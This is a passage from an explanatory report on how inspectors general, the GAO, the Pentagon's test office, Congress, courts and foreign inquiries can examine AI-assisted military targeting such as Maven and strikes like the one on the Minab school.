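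The auditor also has to decide what qualifies as an error before counting errors. A strike on a lorry full of vegetables because a model misidentified it as a rocket launcher is a clear case. If a clinic is hit because it is still listed as the barracks it was two years ago, the error is in the data, even if the model described the building's shape correctly. In a third case, the target is military but three families live upstairs, and the error is in the casualty estimate. A single total would combine failures that have different causes and remedies.

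The best check on a target's identity is a source that was not used in the targeting, such as residents' testimony, older photographs or local records. Such evidence was easy to find for the Minab school, which even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up, according to a Reuters report that Semafor cites. A weapons store in an ordinary house appears in no directory, so the auditor may have to rely on intelligence from the same agencies that nominated the target.

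## What can inspectors general, state auditors and test offices examine?

Three US bodies can request classified targeting records and do not report to the commanders who order strikes: the Defense Department's inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and the Pentagon's test office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation.

| Body | What it may demand | Whom it reports to | What can stop it |
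|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Department records and access to staff; testimony under subpoena from people outside the government | The defence secretary and Congress | The secretary, if the work needs operational plans or intelligence |
| GAO | Records of federal agencies and of some contractors, through a court if necessary | Congress | The president, for certain intelligence activities and internal deliberations |
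| Test office | Any department record the director considers necessary | The defence secretary and Congress | The secretary, who directs the office and sets its staffing |

The most important exception applies to the inspector general. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* gives the secretary "authority, direction, and control" over any audit or investigation that needs sensitive operational plans, intelligence, or other material whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary may prohibit such work or stop it partway after deciding that national security requires it. Because a target record consists largely of intelligence, this power would cover almost any serious assessment of AI targeting.

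If the secretary formally blocks the inspector general's work, the inspector general must notify committees in both houses of Congress within 30 days, and the secretary must send them reasons within another 30. A block would therefore be politically awkward, but the committees can't overturn it under this provision.

The subpoena power also has a gap. The inspector general could compel a Palantir engineer to testify but not one of the department's own civilian analysts, because the law requires "procedures other than subpoenas" for federal employees. In practice, the inspector general has to ask them. Hegseth declined an interview when the inspector general's office, DoD OIG, examined his use of the messaging app Signal to share details of strikes in Yemen. The app had also automatically deleted some of the messages, so the evaluators relied partly on a transcript that The Atlantic had published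 (DoD OIG 2025). They still established that some of what he sent matched information Central Command had classified as secret.

### A classified evaluation of Maven

The DoD's inspector general has already examined Maven, jointly with the inspector general of the NGA, the agency that supplies Maven's image models. DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024) opened the evaluation, and the two offices issued their report on 10 February 2026, 18 days before the war with Iran began. The report is classified. Its public entry, DoD OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* (2026), offers no redacted version and does not disclose the report's one recommendation. But NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) contains an unclassified summary that includes the recommendation.

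According to that summary, the evaluators asked how effectively the NGA had integrated Maven into its own work and supplied it to the rest of the department. They found "significant progress", in line with department policy, but also that the agency had no formal process for prioritising, standardising and maintaining Maven's AI capabilities. They recommended that it write one, with milestones and a procedure for handling user requests.

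The summary contains nothing about how often the models are wrong or about any strike. The classified text may go further, but the evaluators' stated objective was to assess integration, and an agency can integrate a model well even if the model is inaccurate. The recommendation could still help a later assessor, because a documented process for fielding models might leave the record of versions and changes needed for a replay.

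In June 2026 the DoD OIG began checking the status of its open recommendations on AI. Its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) covers five earlier reports, including the one on Maven and a 2024 evaluation of how the chief AI office governs and buys AI. If the follow-up goes well for the NGA, it will show that the agency now has a written process, but not that Maven identifies targets correctly.

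### The May 2026 report on civilian harm

The office has published much more about civilian harm mitigation, meaning the staff, data and procedures a military uses to foresee, reduce and examine harm to civilians. In August 2022 the department adopted an action plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions, due for completion by the end of September 2025. DoD OIG (2026) examined how effectively the department had carried out the plan and whether it had followed the guidance and met the deadlines.

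The evaluators worked from October 2024 to September 2025. They sent questions to the armed services, regional commands and intelligence agencies, and compared the answers with supporting documents. They visited the Joint Special Operations Command and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Congress requires the department to run the Center, which advises commands on avoiding harm. The evaluators also met nine outside organisations, including Airwars.

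Policy officials refused to let the inspector general's evaluators observe a meeting of the plan's steering committee or open the software that tracked the plan's progress. The officials said the data in the software was too poor to support conclusions, but poor data is a reason for an auditor to examine it. The evaluators were refused access to the software even though the inspector general's right of access looks broad in the statute. The report attributes the refusals to policy officials and mentions no order from the secretary.

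The evaluators' first assessment, in February 2025, was fairly favourable. They rated seven objectives "mostly complete" and four "partially complete" in the main text, although their appendix lists six and five. The labels were generous. An objective was mostly complete if more than half of its actions were, and an action was mostly complete if more than half of the organisations responsible for it had finished or were on track. If an objective had 12 actions, each assigned to ten organisations, it could be rated mostly complete with six organisations on track for each of seven actions, which is only 42 of its 120 assignments, and none finished.

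Progress then reversed. In February 2025 the acting head of policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed abolishing the Center or cutting it drastically, and the Army also wanted to scrap the plan and the policy behind it. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the department acted as if he had. The steering committee did not meet again after December 2024. One command had largely given up its civilian harm staff and functions by March 2025, according to an official there. By July the evaluators considered all 11 objectives at risk, and the department fully completed none of them by the deadline.

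Some of the problems began before the cuts. The steering committee took until December 2024, more than two years into the plan, to settle which offices were responsible for which actions, and many organisations struggled to hire qualified people.

The Army also stopped paying for a database that would have given every command the same way to report and store incidents of civilian harm. According to the main text, the database was on track for first use on 1 October 2025. But users who tested it found it unusable, according to the appendix, so it might have been late even with more money. Without it, an auditor who wanted to know whether strikes involving AI harmed more civilians than other strikes would have to collect incidents from separate commands, which might not have recorded the same things.

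Two lesser findings bear more directly on AI. The Joint Staff had not standardised how confident an approver must be before treating a target as positively identified. It had added common terms for certainty throughout its doctrine, which is only advisory. If a model gives a building a confidence score of 80 percent, an auditor has no department-wide threshold to compare it with. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked only for common terminology. DoD OIG's *Management Advisory* (2026), which is classified, covers the subject further and makes two recommendations.

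The other finding is that the Joint Staff's guidance sets no minimum standard for how a command assesses civilian harm after a strike, such as a list of questions that every assessment must answer. An obvious question to include would be "Did software contribute to this target, and which version?"

### How many people were left?

The evaluators wrote that commands had lost or reassigned many of their specialists, but gave few numbers. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, by an author from the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict, gives more. The department had hired more than 160 people for this work by the end of 2024, and about 10 percent of that staff remained in 2026. The Center of Excellence shrank from nearly 40 people to seven. The department had once estimated that the plan needed $72.8 million. Congress provided $11.6 million for 2026,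 after the Pentagon asked for cuts.

According to Stars and Stripes, Admiral Cooper told lawmakers that nine of the ten people assigned to reducing civilian harm at Central Command had moved to other posts. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials interviewed by Bloomberg named such cuts among the problems behind the Minab strike. Airwars has recorded more than 300 incidents of civilian harm in Iran. If one remaining specialist spent two working days assessing each incident, the work would take over two years. An auditor might later find that many of those assessments did not exist.

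### The department's reply, and a charge of whitewash

The evaluators recommended that the Joint Staff work with the Center on sample guidance and training for commands, and that the policy office write a plan for complying with the two laws on civilian harm. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, did not accept that a plan was necessary. He argued that the department already complied because it had named a senior official for civilian casualties and the Center still had full-time staff. The evaluators answered that having the official and the Center is not enough, because the laws assign specific work to both.

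The Joint Staff asked for several conclusions to be deleted, including one that the steering committee had tracked progress badly. It said it had verified the commands' reports. The evaluators could not confirm this, since the evidence was in software they weren't allowed to open, and they kept the conclusion. Both recommendations were still unresolved when the report was published, and the inspector general cannot order anyone to carry them out. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it remained committed to minimising civilian harm and meeting its legal obligations.

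Wes Bryant, the Center's former chief of civilian harm assessments, called the report a "whitewash" in The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). He said it ignored that officials had targeted the whole enterprise for immediate shutdown, that 90 percent of the posts were gone, and that the Center was now "a shell on paper" with no budget or authority.

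Bryant lost his job after blowing the whistle on the cuts, so he is not a neutral witness, but his figure agrees with Just Security's and with Cooper's for Central Command. He also has a point about the evaluators' tone, since they described the collapse of a programme meant to carry out a legal duty and concluded only that the department "may not comply" with its policy. But they recorded the proposals to abolish the Center, with dates, which makes it unlikely that they deliberately ignored them. The Intercept overstates the findings when it describes all 133 actions as incomplete. The evaluators found that no objective was fully complete, which would be true even if only one action in each were unfinished.

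The evaluators gathered evidence about the people and procedures that might catch a bad target, whether the mistake came from software or from an analyst. They did not examine any AI model, measure error rates or reconstruct strikes. They finished their fieldwork five months before the Iran war, so they could not have looked at Minab.

### The boat strikes

The inspector general's next evaluation comes closer to individual targeting decisions. Since September 2025 US forces have attacked boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that the administration says carry drugs, killing as many as 250 people. On 11 May 2026 DoD OIG's *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026) announced that evaluators would determine whether the military had followed its own six-phase targeting procedure in the region. Newsday (2026) lists the phases as commander's intent, target development,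 analysis, decision, execution and assessment. The evaluators will not consider whether the strikes were legal.

The announcement does not mention AI. Evaluators who follow a target through all six phases could still come across it, most likely in target development and analysis. The office also reserved the right to revise its objective. A United Nations expert had counted 68 strikes by September, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*. That is few enough for a small team to read every target record instead of drawing a sample.

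The procedure changed while the evaluators were examining it. Southern Command stopped the strikes in late June, partly to evaluate how it conducted them, and resumed in August with new guidance meant to improve how it identifies boats. It has refused to describe the changes. The evaluators may now have to judge the earlier and later strikes against different guidance. The revision suggests that the command thought it could identify boats better, but it does not show that any particular strike hit the wrong boat.

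The inspector general's office would not give a timeline for the evaluation when Air Force Times covered the announcement in May. DoD OIG (2026) listed a report on the Iran war among its publications from late August to mid-September, but no result from this evaluation. The public may not see much of the eventual result. Washington Examiner's *US military's Operation Southern Spear has cost more than $640 million* reports that Southern Command had already told the inspector general it could not give a publicly releasable explanation of how it chooses between striking a boat and intercepting it.

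### What the Government Accountability Office has found

The GAO can sue an agency for its records, but the inspector general cannot sue the department. Under Title 31 of the U.S. Code, the GAO's head, the comptroller general, first writes to the agency, which has 20 days to answer. The comptroller general can then report a refusal to Congress and the president, and sue after another 20 days. But the GAO may not sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or the budget director can also withhold some internal deliberations by certifying that their release would seriously impair the government's operations. The intelligence exception could easily apply to a request for a target record.

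The GAO's work on military AI has mostly been about management. In 2023 it reported that the Defense Department had no department-wide guidance for buying AI, and later that year that the department had not fully defined its AI workforce. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations on the department's policies for testing weapons, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). This work doesn't measure how well a targeting model performs, but a department that has not fully defined its AI workforce will have difficulty finding enough specialists to check one.

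According to the DoD OIG's summary of a March 2024 GAO review, the civilian harm plan had taken up 61 of 68 recommendations from nine earlier studies, but some officials did not know what would count as an improvement. Officials in one part of the department said they did not know what the plan was ultimately supposed to achieve. The GAO recommended goals and measures for judging the plan's effect, and the department disagreed. Two years later, the inspector general could count how many actions were under way but had no agreed measure of whether they had made strikes safer for civilians.

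The GAO's methods would also suit the military's ageing database of foreign sites, known as MIDB, which the Defense Intelligence Agency has spent years replacing. Auditors could take a random sample of entries, check when anyone last reviewed them, and compare the entries with recent imagery, all without having to question commanders' decisions. An outdated entry is dangerous whether a person or a model uses it, so the audit would be useful even where nobody can establish what the AI did.

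### The test office

By law, operational testing means trying equipment in realistic combat conditions, with typical military users, to find out whether it is effective. That is close to the combined test of software and operators that Shoker and Dorsey want. The test office sends its annual report to the secretary and Congress at the same time, so nobody in the department can hold it back from legislators to make it more favorable.

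The test office's strongest power is that a major weapons programme may not go into full production until the office has reported on realistic tests. This works better for ships and missiles than for software such as Maven, which has no production line to hold up. Maven's developers also keep changing it, so a test of one version may be out of date before the report is finished. The office would have to test repeatedly, which requires staff.

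In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46, saying that a review had found redundant and non-essential work. Some duplication is plausible, since the armed services run their own test organisations. But those organisations belong to the services that want the equipment, and the central office exists partly to check their work.

### Independence against access

The inspector general's independence was weakened more directly. In January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed Robert Storch, the department's inspector general, and more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for such dismissals. That September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general. An acting head signed DoD OIG's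 *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers April to September 2025. According to Just Security, the past ties of Storch's eventual successor to the administration have raised doubts about the office's political independence.

The civilian harm evaluation began under Storch and continued after his removal. The published evaluation contradicted the under secretary and the Joint Staff, which is evidence against the office having become a mouthpiece. But publication was slow. The evaluators circulated a draft on 30 September 2025 and had both replies by early January, yet the report did not appear until May. By then the United States had fought an air war with a fraction of its former civilian harm staff. Outsiders cannot tell whether the wording softened or the schedule slipped because of who was in charge.

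The comptroller general is much harder to remove, because only Congress can cut short the 15-year term. If independence were all that mattered, the GAO would be the better choice to investigate a strike such as Minab. But the inspector general's office routinely handles classified targeting material, and its evaluators already work in the headquarters where the records are. If the secretary allowed it, they could probably examine the target record and system logs sooner than the GAO could win a lawsuit for access. If the secretary opposed an investigation, the GAO would have the advantage, provided that the records fall outside the intelligence exception.

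### Could an auditor verify the 97 percent claim?

The AI assistant's reported 97 percent saving in validating civilian information is a good test case for any of these bodies because it comes from an exercise rather than a real strike. An auditor would first need to know what "validating" meant. It could mean checking that a school's coordinates match a map, which software can do quickly, or checking that the building is still a school, which is harder and more important.

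The comparison also depends on who did the work by hand. If the assistant takes three minutes, a novice 100 and an experienced analyst 40, the saving is 97 percent against the novice but 92.5 percent against the analyst. The saving also depends on whether the timing includes checking the assistant's answer. If somebody spends 20 minutes doing that, the saving against the novice falls to 77 percent. The auditor would therefore need the timing records for both methods, the list of sites, and the instructions the staff received.

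To check whether the answers were right, the auditor would also need a large set of sites whose real use someone has established independently. Suppose staff working by hand miss 5 percent of schools, clinics and other protected sites, and the auditor wants to know whether the assistant misses 10 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the auditor would need about 430 protected sites for each method. Having both methods check the same sites could reduce the number needed, but a single exercise may still not include enough.

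The assistant can also validate only information that someone has collected. The DoD OIG found that the commands' intelligence products lacked the knowledge of the civilian environment that the action plan was supposed to add. If a school is missing from the file, it might stay missing even if the software checks the rest quickly.

Finally, the auditor would have to find out what staff did with the time they saved. If each check took three minutes instead of 100, they could check the same sites far more often, which would help them notice when a building's use had changed. They could also check 33 times as many sites. With a 5 percent miss rate, checking 3,300 protected sites instead of 100 would raise the number missed from five to 165 and the number correctly identified from 95 to 3,135. Whether civilians would be safer depends on what commanders would have done with the other 3,200 sites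 if nobody had checked them.

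## What can legislatures, courts and public inquiries compel?

Congress can demand military records without the defence secretary's agreement. Its committees can issue subpoenas, hold hearings, receive classified briefings, write reporting duties into law and withhold money. They could in principle use any of these powers to obtain a target record or a system log. Committees routinely handle classified documents, so secrecy alone does not determine whether they may see these records.

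### Subpoenas and letters

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, and in practice the majority party decides whether a congressional committee issues one. If an official refuses to comply, the full chamber can vote to hold them in contempt. The Justice Department, which is part of the same administration as the Pentagon, then decides whether to prosecute. The chamber can sue instead, but that is slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear from him until June 2021. At that pace, a subpoena for targeting logs issued in January 2027 would produce its first answers in March 2029.

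The minority party in Congress can do little more than ask for information. In 2017 the Justice Department advised that individual members, including the senior minority member of a committee, have no power to conduct oversight unless their chamber or committee delegates it to them. The more than 120 House Democrats who wrote to the Pentagon in March about AI and the school strike therefore had no ready way to compel a reply. An old statute does let any seven members of the House oversight committee request information from an agency without the majority's consent. Democrats won an appeal allowing them to sue under it, but they dropped the case in 2023 before the Supreme Court could hear it, and the Court then vacated the ruling.

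Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). They will then have the votes to issue subpoenas, but enforcing them will still require the Justice Department's help or a lawsuit.

### Briefings and budgets

Classified briefings are quicker, but the public must then rely on what those who attend choose to say. In December 2025, senior lawmakers watched video of a US attack on a boat in the Caribbean, in which a second strike killed two survivors of the first. Jim Himes, a Democrat, left deeply troubled, while Tom Cotton, a Republican, defended the strikes as lawful. Nobody outside the briefing could check either account against the video.

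A briefing about AI would also be weak evidence, because the department chooses what to show. A senator who reads on a slide that analysts validated a target cannot tell how many seconds they spent on it. The committee would need the log itself, and staff with the security clearance and technical knowledge to read it.

Congress can also make money conditional on disclosure. The defence act for fiscal 2026 withheld a quarter of the travel budget for Hegseth's office until the armed services committees received unedited video of the boat strikes. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds many similar travel restrictions in the Senate's new bill. One section of *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would withhold 15 percent of an Air Force travel budget until Congress receives a strategy for maintaining the Minuteman III nuclear missile. Congress could attach the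 same condition to the target record of a particular strike. The sums are small, but it is easy to tell whether the department has delivered the document.

Larger threats are harder to enforce. The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action* reports that in early December 2026 Senate Democrats were pressing for a ban on federal spending on "offensive" operations against Iran. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, doubted that Congress could enforce such a limit, given the president's constitutional power to defend the country. A funding ban might also stop future strikes without revealing anything about past ones.

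### The September 2026 hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot advance legislation, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. The five witnesses named by Military Times all came from outside the government. They could propose ways to audit AI-assisted decisions but had no Pentagon records to present.

The military ethicist Chapa told the commission that policymakers should ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards, rather than concentrate on its degree of autonomy. He warned that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system arrived at a recommendation. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to explain a model's internal calculations, but less serious for an assessor who has the system logs.

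Mysyshyn asked for tests under realistic time pressure and for decisions that investigators can trace throughout a system's life. Feldstein wanted the Pentagon to conduct after-action reviews of its own operations to establish whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets and whether their errors had contributed to civilian deaths.

Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA made the most specific proposal. She wanted the Pentagon to disclose whether AI contributed to the civilian casualties it reports to Congress each year. Section 1057 of an earlier defence act requires these annual reports on casualties from the Pentagon's operations, but they don't have to include AI's role.

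Such a change would require few resources, and it would give commands a reason to link AI output to individual strikes, which Central Command apparently could not do in the al-Rawi case. But each entry would need to name the tool and the step at which staff used it to be informative. The reports would also cover only deaths the military accepts, and the coalition against Islamic State accepted far fewer than Airwars counted.

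### What the two defence bills would require

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act almost every year to set military policy. The act for fiscal 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many meant to speed up adoption of the technology, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The bills for fiscal 2027 deal more directly with targeting.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) traces most of the Senate committee's text to a bill by Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts to one by Mark Kelly. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. The table draws on Liang and on Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which compares the two versions.

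| | Senate committee's bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and AI that supports or influences decisions on the use of force |
| Records | Systems must keep records of target selection data and logic | The Pentagon must write rules on auditability and traceability |
| Incidents | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | A reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
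| Testing | Reviews before fielding, and tests in realistic conditions | The Pentagon must write rules on testing and evaluation |

The Senate's record-keeping rule would help an investigator most, provided that "logic" means something usable. For a system built on fixed rules, "logic" could mean the list of rules that a target satisfied. An image-recognition model has no such list, so the department might comply by storing a confidence score and the threshold it passed, which would be useful, or a language model's written explanation, which would be weaker evidence. According to Just Security, the separate Senate bills give little guidance on what the military must keep if someone is to reconstruct a decision later.

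Parts of the Senate framework also fit weapons better than they fit Maven. The framework defines "ultimate human responsibility" partly as a commander's ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate "the use of force by the system", but Maven only recommends targets. The separate bills also focus on weapons. Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), concerns the use of force by autonomous weapon systems, according to its official title. Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), adds semi-autonomous ones.

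The House wording covers decision-support systems more clearly. It would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to AI used for planning, target development and the choice of weapon. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls this a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told the magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but worried that officials would be slow to loosen the rules as the technology improved.

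The effect of the House version would depend on the Pentagon, the department it is meant to restrain. In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the same directive, so officials could write strict rules on auditability or mention the subject in a sentence.

### Incidents, near misses and tests

The Senate's inclusion of near misses is important. Suppose a model mislabels 100 out of 5,000 proposed targets and analysts catch 90 of the mistakes. A repository limited to errors found after a strike would contain at most ten cases, while one that included near misses could contain all 100, enough to show whether the model fails mainly at night or in cities. Including near misses would work only if busy analysts reported the mistakes they caught.

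According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the House programme would cover AI systems from development through to operation. This is broader than targeting, and much of the information it collects may concern software security.

Either collection could miss a strike like the one on the Minab school. If software processes an outdated database entry as designed, staff may see no AI failure to report. Just Security notes that few of the separate bills require anyone to monitor civilian harm, or failures that arise when people rely too heavily on a machine.

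The Senate bill would have the Pentagon's test office confirm that systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Liang points out that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The bill also sets no limit on a system's error rate. Elissa Slotkin's separate bill would have banned autonomous weapons that kill without appropriate human judgement, with waivers only for systems that make no more errors than a trained human operator. Maven would have failed that test on the old figures for recognising tanks. The Senate committee made the ban stricter by removing the waiver, which also removed the error benchmark.

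Schiff's bill would have required tests with a realistic civilian presence and an assessment of how operators interact with the machine. An auditor would learn more from those results than from a general finding that a system works as intended.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as the committee reported it in June, also lists a pilot programme on technology to authenticate and attribute human authorisation for "consequential actions". If the Pentagon applied the technology to targeting, an investigator could be more certain of who had approved a strike, but not of what that person had considered.

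### Who could read the records?

Neither Just Security nor Liang describes a right of access in either bill for anyone outside the government. The records would belong to the Pentagon, and others could see them only under the present rules. The inspector general and the GAO would face the same limits as now. Congressional committees could issue subpoenas. Journalists and the families of people killed in a strike would have to rely on freedom of information requests.

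The bills would therefore create more evidence without giving more people the right to see it. That would still be an improvement, because a subpoena can only obtain logs that exist.

The largest omission is a required review after a strike that harms civilians. Just Security finds no such requirement in any of the separate Senate bills, and no systematic duty to assess the risk to civilians before the military fields a system. A review clause would need a deadline, a trigger such as a credible report of civilian deaths, and an order to preserve the model versions, data and logs immediately. Without such a clause, the military could follow the Senate's record-keeping rule for every strike even if nobody read the records of the strikes that went wrong.

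### The bill in December 2026

The House narrowly passed its version on 22 July, with Democrats objecting mainly to the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The Senate never debated its version. A vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes required, again because of Iran and also because of the size of the budget. Staff of the two armed services committees began merging the texts anyway in September.

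On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took a procedural step towards combining the defence bill with a stopgap measure to fund the government after 11 December. He said the text might appear that weekend (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Negotiators had not yet published a joint text, so it was unclear whether it would include the Senate's record-keeping rule, or whether it would include the House's broader coverage. Legal 500 expected the bill to become law eventually, but Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, was unsure that Trump would sign it.

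### Freedom of information suits

Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency refuses, regardless of which party controls Congress. Agencies may withhold properly classified material. Judges can inspect the documents in private but usually defer to the agency's sworn explanation for withholding them.

These suits can still produce many records. In 2017, Azmat Khan of The New York Times began requesting the military's assessments of civilian casualty claims from the war against Islamic State. She and the newspaper sued and obtained 1,311 of them, and the paper reported on them in December 2021. The documents showed how staff had reasoned about individual strikes, including cases where they had misread video. A comparable release on AI targeting would be valuable even four years late, if the military had noted the software's role in its assessments.

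Public statements by officials can weaken a claim of secrecy. In 2013 an appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had any records about drone strikes, because senior officials had already discussed the strikes publicly. But officials waive secrecy only for information as specific as what they disclosed. Since Admiral Cooper has said that his forces used AI in Iran, the Pentagon would struggle to deny having records about that use, but his statement would not force it to release the log for an individual target.

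### State secrets and political questions

People harmed by a strike face greater obstacles. The federal law that allows negligence suits against the government excludes claims arising in foreign countries. Victims have therefore sued under other laws, but two doctrines have usually blocked their suits.

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosure would pose a reasonable danger to national security. The Supreme Court established its modern form in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows had sued over the crash of a B-29 bomber that killed their husbands, civilian engineers who were testing secret equipment. The Court did not read the accident report before letting the Air Force withhold it. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures, and the families argued that it contained no military secrets.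 Judges may now examine the evidence in private, but they still give great weight to the government's account of the danger.

A court that applies the political question doctrine ends a case earlier, by ruling that the Constitution leaves the matter to the president or Congress. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that American cruise missiles had destroyed in 1998. The owners said the United States had wrongly linked their factory to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. A family whose home appeared on a target list because of a faulty AI label would make much the same complaint.

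The same court dismissed a suit in 2017 over a drone strike in Yemen. The bin Ali Jaber family said that the strike had killed a policeman and his relative, a preacher who spoke out against al-Qaeda. They asked only for a declaration that the strike was unlawful. The court ruled that it could not second-guess the executive's decision to attack. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the ruling, called congressional oversight "a joke" in a separate opinion.

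### An algorithm in court

In 2017 two journalists, Ahmad Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, sued the US government. Both believed they were on a list of people the United States intended to kill, and they wanted a court to order their removal. The case began with documents leaked by Edward Snowden that described SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme that searched phone records for people who travelled and communicated like al-Qaeda couriers. One of its highest-scoring results was Zaidan, who worked for Al Jazeera and had interviewed bin Laden. Abdul Kareem, an American, said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes in Syria.

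The case went through four stages:

1. In 2018 Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claim. The leak suggested that SKYNET had flagged him as a suspected terrorist, but in her view that did not plausibly show that anyone had put him on a kill list.
2. She let Kareem continue. The political question doctrine did not prevent a court from considering whether an American citizen was entitled to due process before his government tried to kill him.
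3. The government invoked the state secrets privilege over whether Kareem was on such a list. Collyer accepted this in 2019 and dismissed his claim too, because the case could not proceed without that information.
4. In 2021 an appeals court ended the case on a different ground. Kareem had not plausibly shown that the United States, and not one of the other forces fighting in Syria, had carried out the strikes.

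The first stage is the most instructive for AI targeting. Zaidan had unusually good evidence that software had singled him out, but he could not connect its output to a decision to target him. He could obtain the records that would have shown the connection only if his case went ahead. Kareem had the same problem proving who had fired at him. The court never examined how accurate SKYNET was or what officials did with its scores.

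Courts outside the United States have asked governments for more information. In 2022 a district court in The Hague ruled that Dutch forces had acted unlawfully in 2007 when they bombed a residential compound in Chora, Afghanistan, because the Dutch state had not produced enough information to justify treating the compound as a military target. Under that approach, a government may lose a case if it withholds its targeting file, even though withholding the file might help it win in an American court.

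### The Hawija inquiry

The Netherlands has also held one of the fullest public inquiries into a single air strike. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, as part of the US-led coalition. The planners had expected no civilian deaths, but the explosives inside blew up and destroyed much of the surrounding neighbourhood, killing at least 70 civilians. The strike did not involve AI, but the inquiry shows how far a country can investigate its own attack when an ally supplied the intelligence.

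The public did not learn that the Dutch were responsible until October 2019, when the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC reported it. The defence minister then set up an independent committee under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister. The committee relied on people's cooperation, unlike an inquiry held by the Dutch parliament, which can hear witnesses under oath.

The committee had access to the defence ministry's files and staff, so it could reconstruct the Dutch side of the decision. It reported in January 2025 that the Dutch had depended heavily on American intelligence and known too little about the civilians living near the factory. It also found that parliament had received late, incomplete and partly incorrect information. Without the ministry's internal papers, outsiders could hardly have established what officials knew when they briefed parliament.

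The committee had no power over the United States, which held much of the intelligence behind the target. Dutch officers had not seen all of that intelligence before the strike, so even full access to Dutch files could not show how the Americans had assessed the site. An ally that receives a target from Maven could be in a similar position. It might have the recommendation and a summary of the evidence, while the United States kept the model, the source data and the logs. A government that wants to be able to investigate its own strikes would have to negotiate access to all three before it joins the operation.

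Even the Dutch records were incomplete. The ministry had said that video of the attack no longer existed, but it announced in March 2025, weeks after the committee reported, that it had found footage at Volkel air base. An inquiry that can only ask for documents depends on the ministry knowing what it has. The committee might have found the video sooner if it had been able to search the archives or question under oath the people who manage them.

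### Britain since the House of Lords report

In the UK, the chair of a public inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 can order witnesses to appear and produce documents, and can hear sensitive evidence in closed session. But a minister decides whether to set up such an inquiry and what it will cover.

Parliament has less access to targeting decisions. Its Intelligence and Security Committee, which may see secret material, examined the 2015 drone strike in Syria that killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State. The committee reported in 2017 that it had seen the intelligence on the threat he posed, but the government refused to give it the key papers on which ministers based their decision. In an AI case, such papers might contain the only explanation ministers received of how much the recommendation depended on software.

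A House of Lords committee studied AI in weapons in 2023. In its report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee called for human control throughout the life of an autonomous weapon and a ban on AI in nuclear command. It also recommended that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and put Parliament at the centre of decisions about them, and warned that Parliament's oversight depends on the information it receives. In 2024, the government rejected the call for a definition. The committee concentrated on autonomous weapons and paid less attention to software that recommends targets to a person.

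Britain has since moved quickly to adopt such software. In its 2025 defence review, the government promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would use AI to help connect sensors, commanders and weapons and cost about £1 billion. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir that includes AI for planning and targeting.

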